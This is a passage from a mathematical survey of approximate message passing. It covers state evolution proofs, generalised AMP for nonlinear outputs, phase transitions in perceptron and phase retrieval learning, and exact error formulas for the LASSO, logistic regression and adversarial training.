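2. The component of Wv along ŵ⁰ is already known, because W is symmetric and so ⟨ŵ⁰, Wv⟩ = ⟨Wŵ⁰, v⟩ = ⟨u¹, v⟩. In every other direction, Wv has the same distribution as W̃v, where W̃ is a fresh copy of W.
3. The known component of Wv is therefore the vector ŵ⁰ multiplied by ⟨u¹, v⟩/‖ŵ⁰‖². Since u¹ is nearly perpendicular to ŵ⁰, the inner product ⟨u¹, v⟩ is close to ⟨u¹, η(u¹)⟩. By Stein's lemma this is close to d·s² times the average of η′, and dividing by ‖ŵ⁰‖² = d·s² leaves the average derivative, which is b₁.

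The known component is thus b₁ŵ⁰, the term that AMP subtracts. This leaves u² = cu¹ + W̃v, up to terms that vanish as d grows. Both parts are Gaussian, and given c and v, W̃v is independent of u¹. Each entry of u² has variance c²s² + ‖v‖²/d, which equals ‖ŵ¹‖²/d by Pythagoras' theorem. The mean square of each estimate therefore becomes the noise variance of the next input, which is state evolution for the symmetric iteration.

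Later steps condition on one linear equation per earlier step and split the new estimate into its projection onto the span of the earlier estimates and a remainder. In regression, the conditioning includes both the products Xŵ and the products Xᵀz from earlier steps, but the result has the same form. In the worked example, the noise at step 1 is 0.479 times the noise at step 0 plus an independent Gaussian of variance 0.150.

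The projections become unstable when the earlier estimates are nearly linearly dependent. Berthier, Montanari and Nguyen (2017), in *State Evolution for Approximate Message Passing with Non-Separable Functions*, deal with this by adding a small random perturbation to each denoiser and letting it shrink to zero at the end. They also simplify the proof by introducing Long AMP, an auxiliary algorithm that carries out the projections explicitly at every step. Long AMP's conditional distribution is easy to write down, and they show that ordinary AMP stays close to Long AMP.

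### Several columns, unequal variances and networks of matrices

Many problems have more than one unknown vector. A multi-index model with k projections has k, so the estimate is a d × k matrix. *State Evolution for General Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2013) proved state evolution for iterates with a fixed number of columns. The denoiser acts on each row as a unit, the Onsager coefficient becomes a k × k matrix of average derivatives, and a k × k covariance matrix replaces the scalar τₜ². Javanmard and Montanari obtain the regression case by placing X and its transpose as blocks of a larger symmetric matrix. Their theorem also proved Rangan's claim for nonlinear outputs.

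The same theorem covers Gaussian matrices with unequal variances, provided the rows and columns fall into a fixed number of groups and the variance of each entry depends only on its row's group and its column's group. State evolution then has one noise level per group. This matters for *spatially coupled* measurements, in which the large variances lie in a band around the diagonal. Extra measurements let AMP recover the first group of unknowns, which then helps it recover their neighbours, and so on along the band.

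According to Javanmard and Montanari, AMP with spatial coupling reaches the information-theoretic limit for compressed sensing, which is the Rényi information dimension. If a tenth of the weights are nonzero and have a continuous distribution, this dimension is 0.1, so any α above 0.1 is enough. Soft thresholding with an ordinary Gaussian matrix needs α above 0.329. The gain comes from both the design of the measurements and a denoiser that uses the exact distribution of the weights.

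Other problems involve several random matrices at once, such as inferring the input of a multilayer network from its output. Researchers used to derive a new AMP algorithm and a new state evolution for each case, often without proof. Gerbelot and Berthier (2021) replaced this case-by-case work with a single theorem in *Graph-based Approximate Message Passing Iterations*. They represent the iteration as a graph in which each edge carries a Gaussian matrix. Each direction along an edge has its own vector and its own nonlinear function, which takes as input all the vectors arriving at the node where that direction starts.

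Linear regression corresponds to two nodes joined by an edge, low-rank estimation to one node with a loop, and a multilayer network to a chain with one edge per layer. These pieces can be joined freely. For example, a loop attached to a chain describes the recovery of a low-rank matrix whose hidden vector is the output of a random network.

Gerbelot and Berthier prove their result by stacking all the vectors into one large symmetric iteration with several columns, to which a version of the earlier theorems applies. The matrices must be independent Gaussians, so the result covers inference in deep networks with random weights, but not the training of those weights.

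### Denoisers that look at neighbouring components

A *separable* denoiser, such as soft thresholding, acts on each component independently of the others. Images call for a non-separable denoiser, because a pixel's neighbours carry information about it. Berthier and colleagues extended state evolution to denoisers that act on the whole vector, provided they are Lipschitz with a constant that does not grow with d. The error in the recursion becomes the limit of (1/d)E‖ηₜ(w⋆ + τₜZ) − w⋆‖², where Z is now a vector of d independent Gaussians. The theorem assumes that such limits exist. The Onsager coefficient is still the sum of the derivatives of each output component with respect to the matching input component, divided by n.

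Calculating d derivatives by hand is tedious for a complicated denoiser, so Berthier and colleagues estimate their sum numerically, using a method they credit to earlier work. They multiply a standard Gaussian vector by a small factor and add it to the input. They then take the inner product of the resulting change in the output with the original Gaussian vector and divide by the small factor. In high dimensions, one or a few random vectors are enough.

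They tested the predictions on two problems:

- Recovering a low-rank matrix from 0.65 random measurements per entry. The denoiser lowers every singular value by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. For 170 × 170 matrices of rank 17, the simulated error already lay very close to the prediction.
- Recovering a 170 × 170 photograph from half as many noisy measurements as pixels. The denoiser replaces each pixel by a weighted average of pixels with similar surroundings. State evolution again tracked the error closely over the iterations.

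Denoisers that act on whole matrices appear again in the analysis of networks whose width grows with the input dimension. *On Universality of Non-Separable Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (2025) studies when state evolution still holds if the denoisers are non-separable and the data are non-Gaussian.

### Denoisers with jumps

Bayati and Montanari's theorem does not cover denoisers with jumps, such as the sign function, which is a natural choice when the weights are ±1. Wireless receivers make hard decisions of this kind. The derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the usual formula gives an Onsager coefficient of zero. AMP then reduces to the uncorrected iteration and no longer follows state evolution.

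Ranasinghe, Takahashi and de Abreu (2026), in *On the State Evolution of Approximate Message Passing with Discontinuous Denoisers*, identify a boundary term missing from the average derivative in the usual formula. The term is the sum, over the denoiser's jumps, of each jump's size times the probability density of the denoiser's input at that point. For weights ±1 with equal probability and the sign denoiser, it equals 2φ(1/τₜ)/τₜ. With α = 2 and σ² = 0.2, the first step has τ₀² = 0.6 and the boundary term is 0.448. Dividing by α gives an Onsager coefficient of 0.224, where the usual formula gives 0.

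Physicists and communications engineers had long used this term on heuristic grounds. Ranasinghe and colleagues proved that AMP with the corrected coefficient follows state evolution for denoisers with finitely many jumps, when X is Gaussian, the noise variance is positive and the number of steps is fixed. The result also covers discontinuous test functions, including the fraction of weights the receiver gets wrong. The proof replaces each jump with a steep ramp, so that the older theorem applies, and bounds the number of inputs close enough to a jump for the replacement to matter.

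Using a ramp in the algorithm itself is less reliable because the measured average derivative falls back to zero if the ramp is so steep that no input lands on it. The boundary term avoids this problem but requires knowing the distribution of the weights. The theorem also requires fixing the denoisers in advance, which rules out thresholds set from the data. In simulations with weights taking four or eight levels, AMP with a hard decision rule failed under the usual coefficient, but with the corrected one it followed state evolution and came close to the Bayes-optimal version.

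### Finite dimensions and the number of steps

The theorems so far concern infinite d and a fixed number of steps. In practice, we also need to know how far a finite problem can deviate from the prediction, and for how many steps the prediction can be trusted. *Finite Sample Analysis of Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (Rush and Venkataramanan, 2016) answered both questions for linear regression with Gaussian matrices. The probability that an average such as the mean squared error deviates from state evolution by a given amount falls exponentially with the problem size. The guarantee holds for up to order log n / log log n steps. *A Non-asymptotic Analysis of Generalized Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (Cademartori and Rush, 2023) extended the exponential bounds to nonlinear outputs and a broad class of rotationally invariant matrices.

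*Dimension-Free Bounds for Generalized First-Order Methods via Gaussian Coupling* (Reeves, 2025) gives a more direct proof, which builds the algorithm's iterates and an idealised Gaussian process from the same random matrix and bounds the distance between them. For a fixed number of steps, the typical size of that distance does not depend on the dimension d, while the vectors have length of order √d, so the root-mean-square error per coordinate is of order 1/√d. The bound covers non-separable Lipschitz functions and a class of algorithms that includes gradient descent. It also allows the number of steps to grow with the dimension, but more slowly than log d.

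Reeves also shows that the bound is close to the best possible in general. The diagonal entries of a symmetric Gaussian matrix have twice the variance of the others, so when the matrix multiplies a fixed vector, the product has twice the variance along that vector that its idealised version has. The Wasserstein-2 distance between the two is therefore √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 times the typical size of a coordinate, whatever the dimension. Some iterations amplify such discrepancies exponentially, and the error can then exceed √d after order log d steps.

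The constant in the upper bound depends on how close the covariance matrix of the noise terms is to being singular. As AMP converges, successive iterates become almost identical and this matrix becomes nearly singular, so the guarantee weakens.

Guarantees for much longer runs exist in special cases. Cademartori and Rush report that Li and Wei proved them for low-rank matrix estimation, over a number of steps of order d divided by a power of log d. Li and Wei's method splits the iterates into a dominant Gaussian part and small residual terms, and tracks the residuals in detail. In 2023 Cademartori and Rush called the extension to linear and generalised linear regression an open question. *State evolution beyond first-order methods I* (2025) extends finite-sample guarantees in a different direction, to iterations that do more at each step than multiply by the data matrix and apply fixed functions.

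The number of steps matters most when AMP starts with no information about the signal. In phase retrieval, where the labels depend only on |⟨x, w⋆⟩|, a random starting vector has an overlap with the truth of order 1/√d. State evolution at a fixed step treats this overlap as zero and predicts that it stays zero. In a finite problem, the overlap can instead grow by a roughly constant factor at each step. With a million unknowns and an overlap that doubles each time, AMP needs about ten steps to move the overlap well away from zero. The number of steps needed grows like log d, which is just beyond the range that Reeves's general bound covers. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2026) analyses this case at finite size and divides the run into three phases.

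## Generalised approximate message passing for nonlinear outputs

A residual is useful only when the label equals the projection ⟨x, w⋆⟩ plus noise. A perceptron label of +1 doesn't determine how far the projection lies above zero, and a phase retrieval label doesn't determine its sign. Generalised approximate message passing (GAMP), Rangan's extension of AMP, replaces the residual with a function that gives the direction and strength of the correction a label implies for the current prediction.

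### The output function

Write zᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, w⋆⟩ for the projection behind label i, and P(y|z) for the probability, or density, of label y given z. Suppose that at some step the student's knowledge of zᵢ amounts to a Gaussian with mean ωᵢ and variance v. The probability of the observed label is then P(yᵢ|z) averaged over that Gaussian, and the output function g is the derivative of its logarithm:

g(y, ω, v) = ∂/∂ω log E[P(y | ω + √v U)] = (E[z | y] − ω)/v,

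where U is a standard Gaussian. By the second form, g is the shift in the best guess of z that the label causes, divided by v. Three rules show how it behaves:

- For linear regression, g = (y − ω)/(σ² + v), which is a rescaled residual.
- For the perceptron, g = y·G(ω/√v)/(√v·Φ(yω/√v)), where G and Φ are the density and distribution function of a standard Gaussian. It is close to zero when the prediction is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.
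- For phase retrieval, z is either y or −y, so E[z | y] = y·tanh(yω/v) and g = (y·tanh(yω/v) − ω)/v.

The form of g comes from belief propagation. Weight j contributes only xᵢⱼwⱼ to zᵢ, an amount of order 1/√d, so we can expand the log-probability of label i to second order in this contribution. The expansion has a linear term, xᵢⱼwⱼg, and a quadratic term, ½xᵢⱼ²wⱼ²g′, where g′ is the derivative of g with respect to ω. Summing over all n nonlinear labels gives a parabola in wⱼ, which is the log-likelihood of a single linear measurement of wⱼ with Gaussian noise. The signal strength of this measurement, the inverse of the noise variance, is r = −α times the average of g′.

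### The algorithm

The rest of GAMP is the familiar denoising step. In the regression algorithm r denoted the denoiser's input. From here on r is the signal strength and u is the input. The denoiser η(u; r) is the posterior mean of a weight S given that S + Z/√r = u, with Z standard Gaussian. For weights with mean zero and variance ρ, the algorithm with one shared variance is:

```
start:   ŵ = 0,  v = ρ,  s = 0
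repeat:
    ω  = X ŵ − v s                    first correction: − v s
    sᵢ = g(yᵢ, ωᵢ, v)                 for every example i
    r  = α · average of sᵢ²
    u  = (Xᵀ s + r ŵ) / r             second correction: + r ŵ
    ŵⱼ = η(uⱼ; r)                     for every weight j
    v  = (1/r) · average of η′(uⱼ; r)
```

As in regression, the first correction is the Onsager term and the second adds the current estimate back before denoising. The first coefficient is an average derivative of the denoiser, and the second is an average derivative of g. The code computes r from the average of s² because this equals the average of −g′ when the student uses the true rule. With Gaussian noise, u becomes ŵ + (1/α)Xᵀ(y − ω), and the algorithm is exactly AMP for regression.

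Rangan's full version keeps a separate variance for every weight and every example. This requires two extra multiplications per iteration by the matrix of squared entries, and the separate variances made almost no difference in his simulations. He also gives a variant that replaces both posterior means with the most probable values, which turns GAMP into a method for maximising a posterior or minimising a regularised training loss.

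He tested the algorithm on a vector of 1000 weights, a tenth of them nonzero, using 500 measurements that passed through a steep S-shaped function and had noise added. GAMP with the true output function had less than a twelfth of the squared error of a version that treated the function as linear. Both versions converged within about 15 iterations.

### The two-number recursion

After any step, the student's prediction ω for an example behaves like √q V and the true projection like √q V + √(ρ−q) U, with V and U independent standard Gaussians, exactly as for a new input. The overlap q therefore fixes how much the labels can still teach, and this gives the Bayes-optimal state evolution:

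1. r = α · E[g(Y, √q V, ρ − q)²], where Y is the label that the rule produces from √q V + √(ρ−q) U.
2. The new q is the mean square of E[S | √r S + Z], the best estimate of one weight from √r times that weight plus Gaussian noise.

The rule for the labels enters only the first equation, and the distribution of the weights only the second.

The noiseless perceptron with standard Gaussian weights takes one line per step. At the start q = 0, so ω = 0 and v = 1. Then g = y·√(2/π), and its square is 2/π whatever the label. With α = 2:

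- r = 2α/π = 1.273;
- q = r/(1 + r) = 0.560;
- the classification error is arccos(√q)/π, or about 23 percent.

This first estimate is a constant times the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The next two steps reduce the error to 19.4 and then 18.2 percent, and the recursion settles at 17.5 percent.

A single number is enough only because the student's assumptions are correct. When they are wrong, Rangan's general state evolution separately tracks the variance of ω, its covariance with z and the variance the algorithm assumes. His straight-line version made wrong assumptions, and its error rose slightly after the seventh iteration, as state evolution had predicted.

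Javanmard and Montanari state that their theorem covers GAMP, but Barbier and colleagues judged the published details insufficient to consider this proved. Barbier and colleagues therefore assume it in their own results on GAMP's prediction error.

### The potential and the optimal error

State evolution describes one algorithm, but its two equations also contain the best error any method can reach. They come from the function behind Barbier and colleagues' formula for the Bayes-optimal overlap:

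f(q, r) = ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − rq/2.

Here Ψ(q) is the average log-probability of a label given the known part √q V of its projection, and ψ(r) is the average log normalising constant in the scalar problem of estimating one weight. Setting the derivative of f with respect to q to zero gives the first equation of the recursion, and doing the same for r gives the second. The fixed points of state evolution are therefore exactly the stationary points of f.

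Minimising over r leaves a function of the overlap alone, F(q), which physicists call the potential. The overlap that maximises F is the Bayes-optimal one, and the maximum equals the limit of (1/d) times the average log-probability of all the labels given the inputs. Barbier and colleagues proved this for any inputs with independent entries of mean zero, equal variance and bounded third moment, provided that the labels are discrete or carry some Gaussian noise, however little.

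The proof gradually turns the learning problem into many separate scalar problems. At time t the labels depend partly on the original projections and partly on fresh Gaussians, and the student also receives a direct noisy measurement of every weight, with a signal strength that grows with t. At t = 1 the weights are decoupled, and the log-probability reduces to ψ and Ψ. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to t contains one unwanted term, proportional to the difference between the overlap and a function of t that can be chosen. Barbier and colleagues set that function equal to the average overlap at each t, which makes the term vanish because the overlap barely fluctuates.

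The last step relies on the student knowing the true prior and the true rule. A weight vector drawn from the posterior then has the same joint distribution with the data as the teacher's vector, which keeps the overlap from fluctuating. The formula fails when the student's assumptions are wrong, so it does not cover ordinary training.

### Easy, hard and impossible

GAMP starts at zero overlap and climbs the potential F until it reaches the first stationary point. The slope of F at q is half the difference between the signal strength that the labels supply at overlap q and the strength needed to sustain that overlap. Where the slope is positive, the labels supply more than enough signal, so the overlap grows. The recursion cannot jump over a stationary point because both equations define increasing functions.

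Whether GAMP is optimal then depends on the shape of F:

- If F has a single maximum, GAMP reaches it, and no method does better.
- If F has two maxima and the left one is higher, GAMP stops at the left one and is still optimal. A better estimate is impossible for any method.
- If F has two maxima and the right one is higher, GAMP stops too early. This is the hard phase, in which the data determine a much better estimate than GAMP finds.

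More data favour larger q, since αΨ(q) increases with q. As α grows, the right maximum overtakes the left one, and the best possible error drops abruptly. GAMP's error drops only at a larger α, where the left maximum disappears. The same pattern occurs in first-order transitions such as freezing, where a liquid can stay liquid below its freezing point. Zdeborová and Krzakala connect this metastability with the difficulty of the computation. In 2017 Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that does better than GAMP between these two values of α, and conjectured that none exists.

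The perceptron with weights ±1 is the standard example. Without noise, adding ln 2 to the maximum of the potential F gives the growth rate, per weight, of the number of ±1 vectors that classify all n examples correctly. At q = 1, F + ln 2 is zero, since only the teacher and vectors almost identical to it remain. For small α, F has a higher maximum at partial overlap, because exponentially many other vectors also fit the labels. Their number shrinks as labels are added and stops being exponential at α ≈ 1.249, above which the labels determine the weights. The threshold cannot be below 1, since each label carries at most one bit and there are d unknown signs.

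GAMP learns the weights perfectly only above α ≈ 1.493. At α = 1.4, the recursion stops at q ≈ 0.79, so GAMP misclassifies about 15 percent of new inputs, while the optimal student misclassifies none. Physicists had already identified α ≈ 1.493 as the point where the left maximum disappears, but did not connect it to the performance of any algorithm. Another early analysis argued that metastable states survive until at least α ≈ 1.628, and speculated that sampling algorithms could not reach perfect learning below that value.

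Discrete weights create the jump here. Barbier and colleagues found no transition when a fifth of the weights are Gaussian and the rest are zero, and GAMP was optimal at every α in that case. Perfect learning also usually requires noiseless labels, because it is a fixed point only if the signal strength r diverges as q approaches ρ. With Gaussian label noise, r never exceeds α/σ².

### When the overlap starts at zero

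The first step from q = 0 gives a useful estimate for the perceptron but not for phase retrieval. In phase retrieval, the two possible values of z, y and −y, are equally likely at ω = 0, so g = 0 for every example, the signal strength is zero, and the overlap stays at zero. The same happens whenever the weights have mean zero and P(y|z) is the same for z and −z.

An infinitesimal push shows whether the algorithm can leave this point. Let q be tiny and scale the weights so that ρ = 1. Then g is approximately ω times (E[z² | y] − 1), so the first equation gives r ≈ αq·E[(E[z² | y] − 1)²]. For a weak signal the second equation returns an overlap of about r. One step therefore multiplies q by

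α · E[(E[z² | y] − 1)²],

and q = 0 is unstable when this factor exceeds 1. What matters is how much a label changes the expected square of the projection. In phase retrieval the label reveals z² completely, and the mean of (z² − 1)² is 2, so the factor is 2α and the threshold is α = 1/2. It does not depend on how the weights are distributed, as long as their mean is zero.

Barbier and colleagues found that, without noise, one measurement per nonzero weight is enough to determine a sparse signal, whether or not the signs of the measurements are known. This is plausible because one could try all 2ⁿ sign patterns and solve a linear problem for each. GAMP, however, needs at least half a measurement per unknown when the signs are missing, no matter how sparse the signal is, whereas with signs the number it needs falls to zero as the signal becomes sparser. If 10 percent of the weights are nonzero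 and α = 0.4, measurements without signs determine the signal up to an overall sign, but GAMP does no better than a blind guess.

The same authors analysed a "door" rule that labels an input by whether |z| exceeds 0.6745, a cutoff that makes both labels equally common. The expected value of z² is 1 before the label is known and either 0.14 or 1.86 after. The factor is then 0.735α, which exceeds 1 when α > 1.36. The table lists the thresholds they computed for noiseless labels.

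| Label | Weights | GAMP leaves q = 0 | Perfect learning possible | GAMP learns perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(z) | ±1 | at any α | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| \|z\| | Gaussian | 0.5 | 1 | 1.128 |
| \|z\| | half zero, half Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| max(0, z) | 80% zero, 20% Gaussian | at any α | 0.4 | 0.589 |
| door | ±1 | 1.36 | 1 | 1.566 |

In the fourth row, the output is max(0, z), so about half the labels are zero and show only that z is negative. These labels do not reduce the number of samples that perfect learning requires in principle, which is exactly twice that of the linear case. However, they do reduce the number that GAMP needs, compared with using the positive labels alone.

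GAMP started exactly at q = 0 stays there, even where that point is unstable. Barbier and colleagues solved this by giving the algorithm a slightly wrong output rule. For the door function, they moved one of the two cutoffs from 0.674489 to 0.6745, which breaks the symmetry and barely reduces accuracy. GAMP then recovered the weights at sample ratios arbitrarily close to the theoretical threshold.

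A more principled remedy is a spectral start, which uses the leading eigenvector of the d × d matrix Σᵢ T(yᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ, where T is a bounded function that gives more weight to examples with large labels. In phase retrieval, a large label means that the input has a large positive or negative component along w⋆, so the weighted sum is stretched along w⋆. The missing sign does not matter because it cancels in xᵢxᵢᵀ.

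Mondelli, Thrampoulidis and Venkataramanan (2021), in *Optimal Combination of Linear and Spectral Estimators for Generalized Linear Models*, compare the spectral estimate with the simpler linear estimate Σᵢ T(yᵢ)xᵢ. For phase retrieval, the spectral estimate correlates with the truth once α exceeds 1/2, but the linear estimate never does, because x and −x have the same label. For perceptron labels, the spectral estimate is useless because the label contains no information about |z|, but the linear estimate works well. At α = 2, their formula gives a cosine of 0.748 between the linear estimate and the truth, which matches the √0.560 from GAMP's first step.

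Both estimates work when the output is max(0, z). They can also be combined, and for one noisy quadratic rule the best combination gave a correlation about 30 percent higher than the better estimate alone. To find the best combination, Mondelli and colleagues designed an AMP algorithm that computes the leading eigenvector by repeated multiplication, then used its state evolution to obtain the joint distribution of both estimates and the true weights.

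Starting GAMP from a spectral estimate avoids the slow escape from a random guess, whose overlap with the truth shrinks as d grows. It does not lower the threshold, because spectral methods work only under the same condition that lets GAMP leave q = 0. It also complicates the proof, because the eigenvector depends on the data matrix, while the standard state evolution theorem assumes an initialisation independent of it.

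### Comparison with general-purpose methods

Because the optimal errors for these problems are known, Barbier and colleagues proposed them as benchmarks. They compared several standard programs with GAMP on a single random data set per problem, and tuned the penalties of the regression methods by hand.

On some problems, standard methods did almost as well as GAMP. Logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty came very close to the optimum for the perceptron with sparse weights, as did the Lasso for noisy linear measurements of a sparse signal. But for the perceptron with ±1 weights, logistic regression with an ℓ2 penalty, which cannot encode the fact that the weights are ±1, did not reach perfect classification near α = 1.493.

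The gaps were wider for nonlinear labels. With max(0, z) and a fifth of the weights nonzero, GAMP succeeded from α = 0.589. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the weights, subject to all the constraints from the labels, succeeded only from about α = 1. For phase retrieval with half the weights nonzero, the convex method PhaseMax needed about four times the theoretical minimum of 0.5 measurements per unknown, while GAMP needed less than twice that minimum.

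GAMP had an advantage in all these tests because it was given the exact rule and the exact distribution of the weights, so the gaps partly reflect that knowledge. The door rule was the hardest test for a method without this information. Two hidden units are enough to represent the rule, one for each of the two parallel planes that separate the classes. Barbier and colleagues trained a larger network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, on inputs of dimension 2500. It learned the rule only approximately, and only with far more data than GAMP needed. Its predictions stayed at chance for a long time before improving. Dropout helped considerably, but additional layers made no difference.

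## Analysing trained models through the fixed points of the algorithm

Unlike Bayes-optimal GAMP, ordinary training uses neither the true rule nor the distribution of the weights. It minimises a loss plus a penalty, and for most losses the resulting weights have no closed-form expression. One can still find their error by designing a GAMP iteration whose fixed points are the trained weights, proving that it converges to them, and computing the error from its state evolution. The iteration is used only in the proof, so nobody has to run it.

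### From the posterior mean to the proximal operator

Suppose that training minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, ⟨xᵢ, w⟩) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where the loss ℓ is convex in its second argument and λ sets the strength of the ridge penalty. Bayes-optimal GAMP starts from a Gaussian guess for each projection, with mean ω and variance v, and moves it to the posterior mean given the label. The training version moves it to

prox(ω) = the value of p that minimises ℓ(y, p) + (p − ω)²/(2v).

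This function is the *proximal operator* of the loss. Its output balances a low loss against closeness to ω, and moves further from ω when v is large. For the squared loss ½(y − p)², it equals (ω + vy)/(1 + v). For the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yp)), it has no closed form, but it can be computed by solving a one-dimensional problem for p.

The output function is again the shift divided by v, g = (prox(ω) − ω)/v. Setting the derivative of the minimised expression to zero gives g = −ℓ′(y, prox(ω)), where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. With the ridge penalty, the denoiser is linear shrinkage, η(u; r) = ru/(r + λ), so v = 1/(r + λ). The signal strength r is now −α times the average of ∂g/∂ω, because the formula based on the squares of g is valid only when the student uses the true rule.

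Two lines of algebra show that a fixed point of this iteration is the trained model:

1. The prediction step is ω = Xŵ − vs, with s = g. By the definition of g, prox(ω) = ω + vs, which equals Xŵ. Therefore s = −ℓ′(y, Xŵ), the negative gradient of the loss at the actual predictions.
2. The weight step is ŵ = (Xᵀs + rŵ)/(r + λ), which simplifies to Xᵀs = λŵ. This is the condition for the gradient of the training objective to vanish.

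The weight step is also a gradient step of size v, since it equals ŵ + v(Xᵀs − λŵ). The same v is the parameter of the proximal operator and multiplies the Onsager term. At a fixed point, the proximal operator adds v·s to the prediction and the Onsager term removes it, so the minimiser does not depend on v.

### Three numbers for the trained model

The state evolution of this iteration tracks the overlap q = ⟨ŵ, w⋆⟩/d, the squared length Q = ‖ŵ‖²/d and the response v. For a trained model, unlike the Bayes-optimal student, q and Q generally differ. The student's ω and the teacher's projection z are jointly Gaussian, with variances Q and ρ and covariance q, and the vector Xᵀs + rŵ behaves like μw⋆ plus Gaussian noise of variance ν. At the fixed point,

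- r = −α E[∂g/∂ω], μ = α E[∂g/∂z], ν = α E[g²];
- v = 1/(λ + r), q = ρμv, Q = (ρμ² + ν)v².

The derivative ∂g/∂z measures how g changes with z through the label. For binary labels, Stein's lemma gives its average as E[g·(z − qω/Q)]/(ρ − q²/Q). The loss appears only in the first line and the penalty only in the second.

The formulas in the first section give the error on new data from q and Q. The response v measures how far training pulls an example's prediction towards its label. The prediction is ω for a new example and prox(ω) for a training example, so the same equations also give the training error.

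For the squared loss, the equations reproduce the errors given in the first section for unpenalised least squares and, with the right penalty, for the Bayes-optimal estimator. They also show how far the training error falls below the test error. With α = 2, σ² = ρ = 1 and λ = 1, the response is v = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, and the mean squared residual is 1.414 on new examples and 0.707 on the training set.

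### The LASSO and the proof of convergence

Knowing the fixed points does not prove that the iteration converges to them. In *The LASSO risk for gaussian matrices*, Bayati and Montanari (2010) proved convergence for the LASSO, which is least squares with the penalty λ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. They also gave the first rigorous formula for the LASSO's limiting error, which physicists had already predicted with the replica method.

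AMP with soft thresholding has a threshold θ instead of a penalty. At a fixed point, the residual z satisfies z = y − Xŵ + bz, where b is the number of nonzero weights divided by n. The corrected residual is therefore 1/(1 − b) times the ordinary one. Substituting it into the thresholding step gives the LASSO's optimality condition with

λ = αθ(1 − b).

State evolution gives θ = κτ and b. The error per weight is ατ² − σ², where τ² is the fixed point of the recursion.

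When d exceeds n, the LASSO objective can be flat in some directions, so a vector with nearly the lowest objective could still be far from the minimiser. Bayati and Montanari first showed that the objective has an almost vanishing subgradient at late AMP iterates. State evolution gives the number of coordinates that are nonzero or close to becoming nonzero, and a positive λ requires b < 1, which keeps this number below n by a fixed fraction. The corresponding columns of X are then far enough from linear dependence to make the objective curve upwards. Moving any other coordinate raises the penalty. Finally, they showed that this set of coordinates hardly changes at late iterations, so the bounds hold at all of those iterations. The distance per weight between AMP and the LASSO therefore vanishes when d goes to infinity first and the number of steps second.

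They compared the formula with simulations at α = 0.64. Each weight was +1 or −1 with probability 0.064 each, and otherwise zero. With the noise they used, the formula gives a minimum error of about 0.096 per weight, against 0.128 for an estimate that is always zero. The minimum lies near λ = 0.37, so the formula can also be used to choose the penalty. The formula already agreed well with the simulations at a few hundred variables. The agreement also held for matrices of random signs, for gene-expression measurements and for binary features from hospital records. In the last two cases the matrix was real, but the weights and noise were simulated.

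### Logistic regression

In the first section's simulations, with α = 5 and signal strength ρ = 5, logistic regression overestimated every effect by a factor of about 1.5. The three-number equations explain this. Maximum likelihood is the case λ = 0 with the logistic loss, and the equation for v then requires the average of 1/(1 + vℓ″) to equal 1 − 1/α. Sur and Candès derived an equivalent system. The fitted coefficients scatter around (q/ρ)w⋆ with variance Q − q²/ρ, and solving the system gives q/ρ = 1.499. In the scaling of the simulations, the predicted standard error is 4.744, which also matches the observed value.

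Their proof starts AMP from a vector that already has the limiting overlap and length, so the state-evolution parameters stay constant. Building this vector requires knowing w⋆, which would make the algorithm useless in practice but is fine in a proof. The proof then has to show that the iterates approach the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The theory is accurate at modest sizes. At α = 10 it predicts an inflation factor of 1.1678. The average over 68,000 simulated fits was 1.1703 with 200 variables and 1.1681 with 800. The theory also corrects the likelihood-ratio test, whose statistic in this case follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by 1.166. After correction, p-values below 0.01 percent occurred 0.008 percent of the time.

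The only unknown in these corrections is ρ. To estimate it, Sur and Candès draw smaller and smaller subsamples until a plane perfectly separates the two classes in about half of them. The sample ratio at which this happens determines ρ. On one simulated data set, the method estimated the inflation factor as 1.511, when the correct value was 1.499.

The method works because perfect separation is also where maximum likelihood breaks down. If some plane puts all the positive labels on one side and all the negative ones on the other, multiplying its weights by a larger number always lowers the loss, and no minimiser exists. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that for Gaussian inputs and balanced labels the estimate exists when α > 1/h and fails to exist when α < 1/h, with

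h = min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²].

Here V is a standard Gaussian multiplied by a ±1 label that the logistic model generates from it with signal strength ρ, and Z is an independent standard Gaussian. If the labels are random, then h = 1/2 and the threshold is α = 2, as Thomas Cover had proved decades earlier. At ρ = 5 the threshold is about 3.1, and it grows without bound as ρ increases, because a stronger signal makes the data easier to separate.

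The proof uses convex geometry instead of AMP, since separation occurs when a random subspace meets a certain cone. Even so, the system of three equations has a unique solution exactly where the estimate exists, and the inflation factor diverges at the boundary. In simulations with 4000 samples and labels that were positive 90% of the time regardless of the inputs, the estimate always existed for α above 4.2 and never below 3.6. The formula for unbalanced labels gives a threshold of 3.9. Any positive ridge penalty removes the threshold, because the penalty eventually outweighs the gain from increasing the norm of the weights.

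### Adversarial training

The same method covers training objectives that are not a plain sum of losses. In adversarial training, the learner minimises the loss on the worst perturbation of each input up to a given size, to protect the model against small malicious changes. For a linear classifier with a decreasing loss, the worst perturbation lowers every margin yᵢ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ by the same amount, which is proportional to a norm of w that depends on which perturbations are allowed.

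Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, tracked this length as an additional quantity. They built a GAMP algorithm for the constrained problem and obtained eight equations, which reduce to the system above when the attack budget is zero. The error under attack is the ordinary error plus the fraction of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attack within the budget can move across the decision boundary.

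When all features have the same variance and are equally easy to attack, the equations show that adversarial training changes either error by at most order 1/α. With several kinds of feature, the effect persists at large α. If the attack acts mainly on directions unrelated to the teacher, strong enough adversarial training neutralises it. If it acts on directions the teacher depends on, protecting against it lowers ordinary accuracy, and the training budget needs tuning. Simulations with d = 1000 already agreed well with the theory.

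### Two other routes to the same equations

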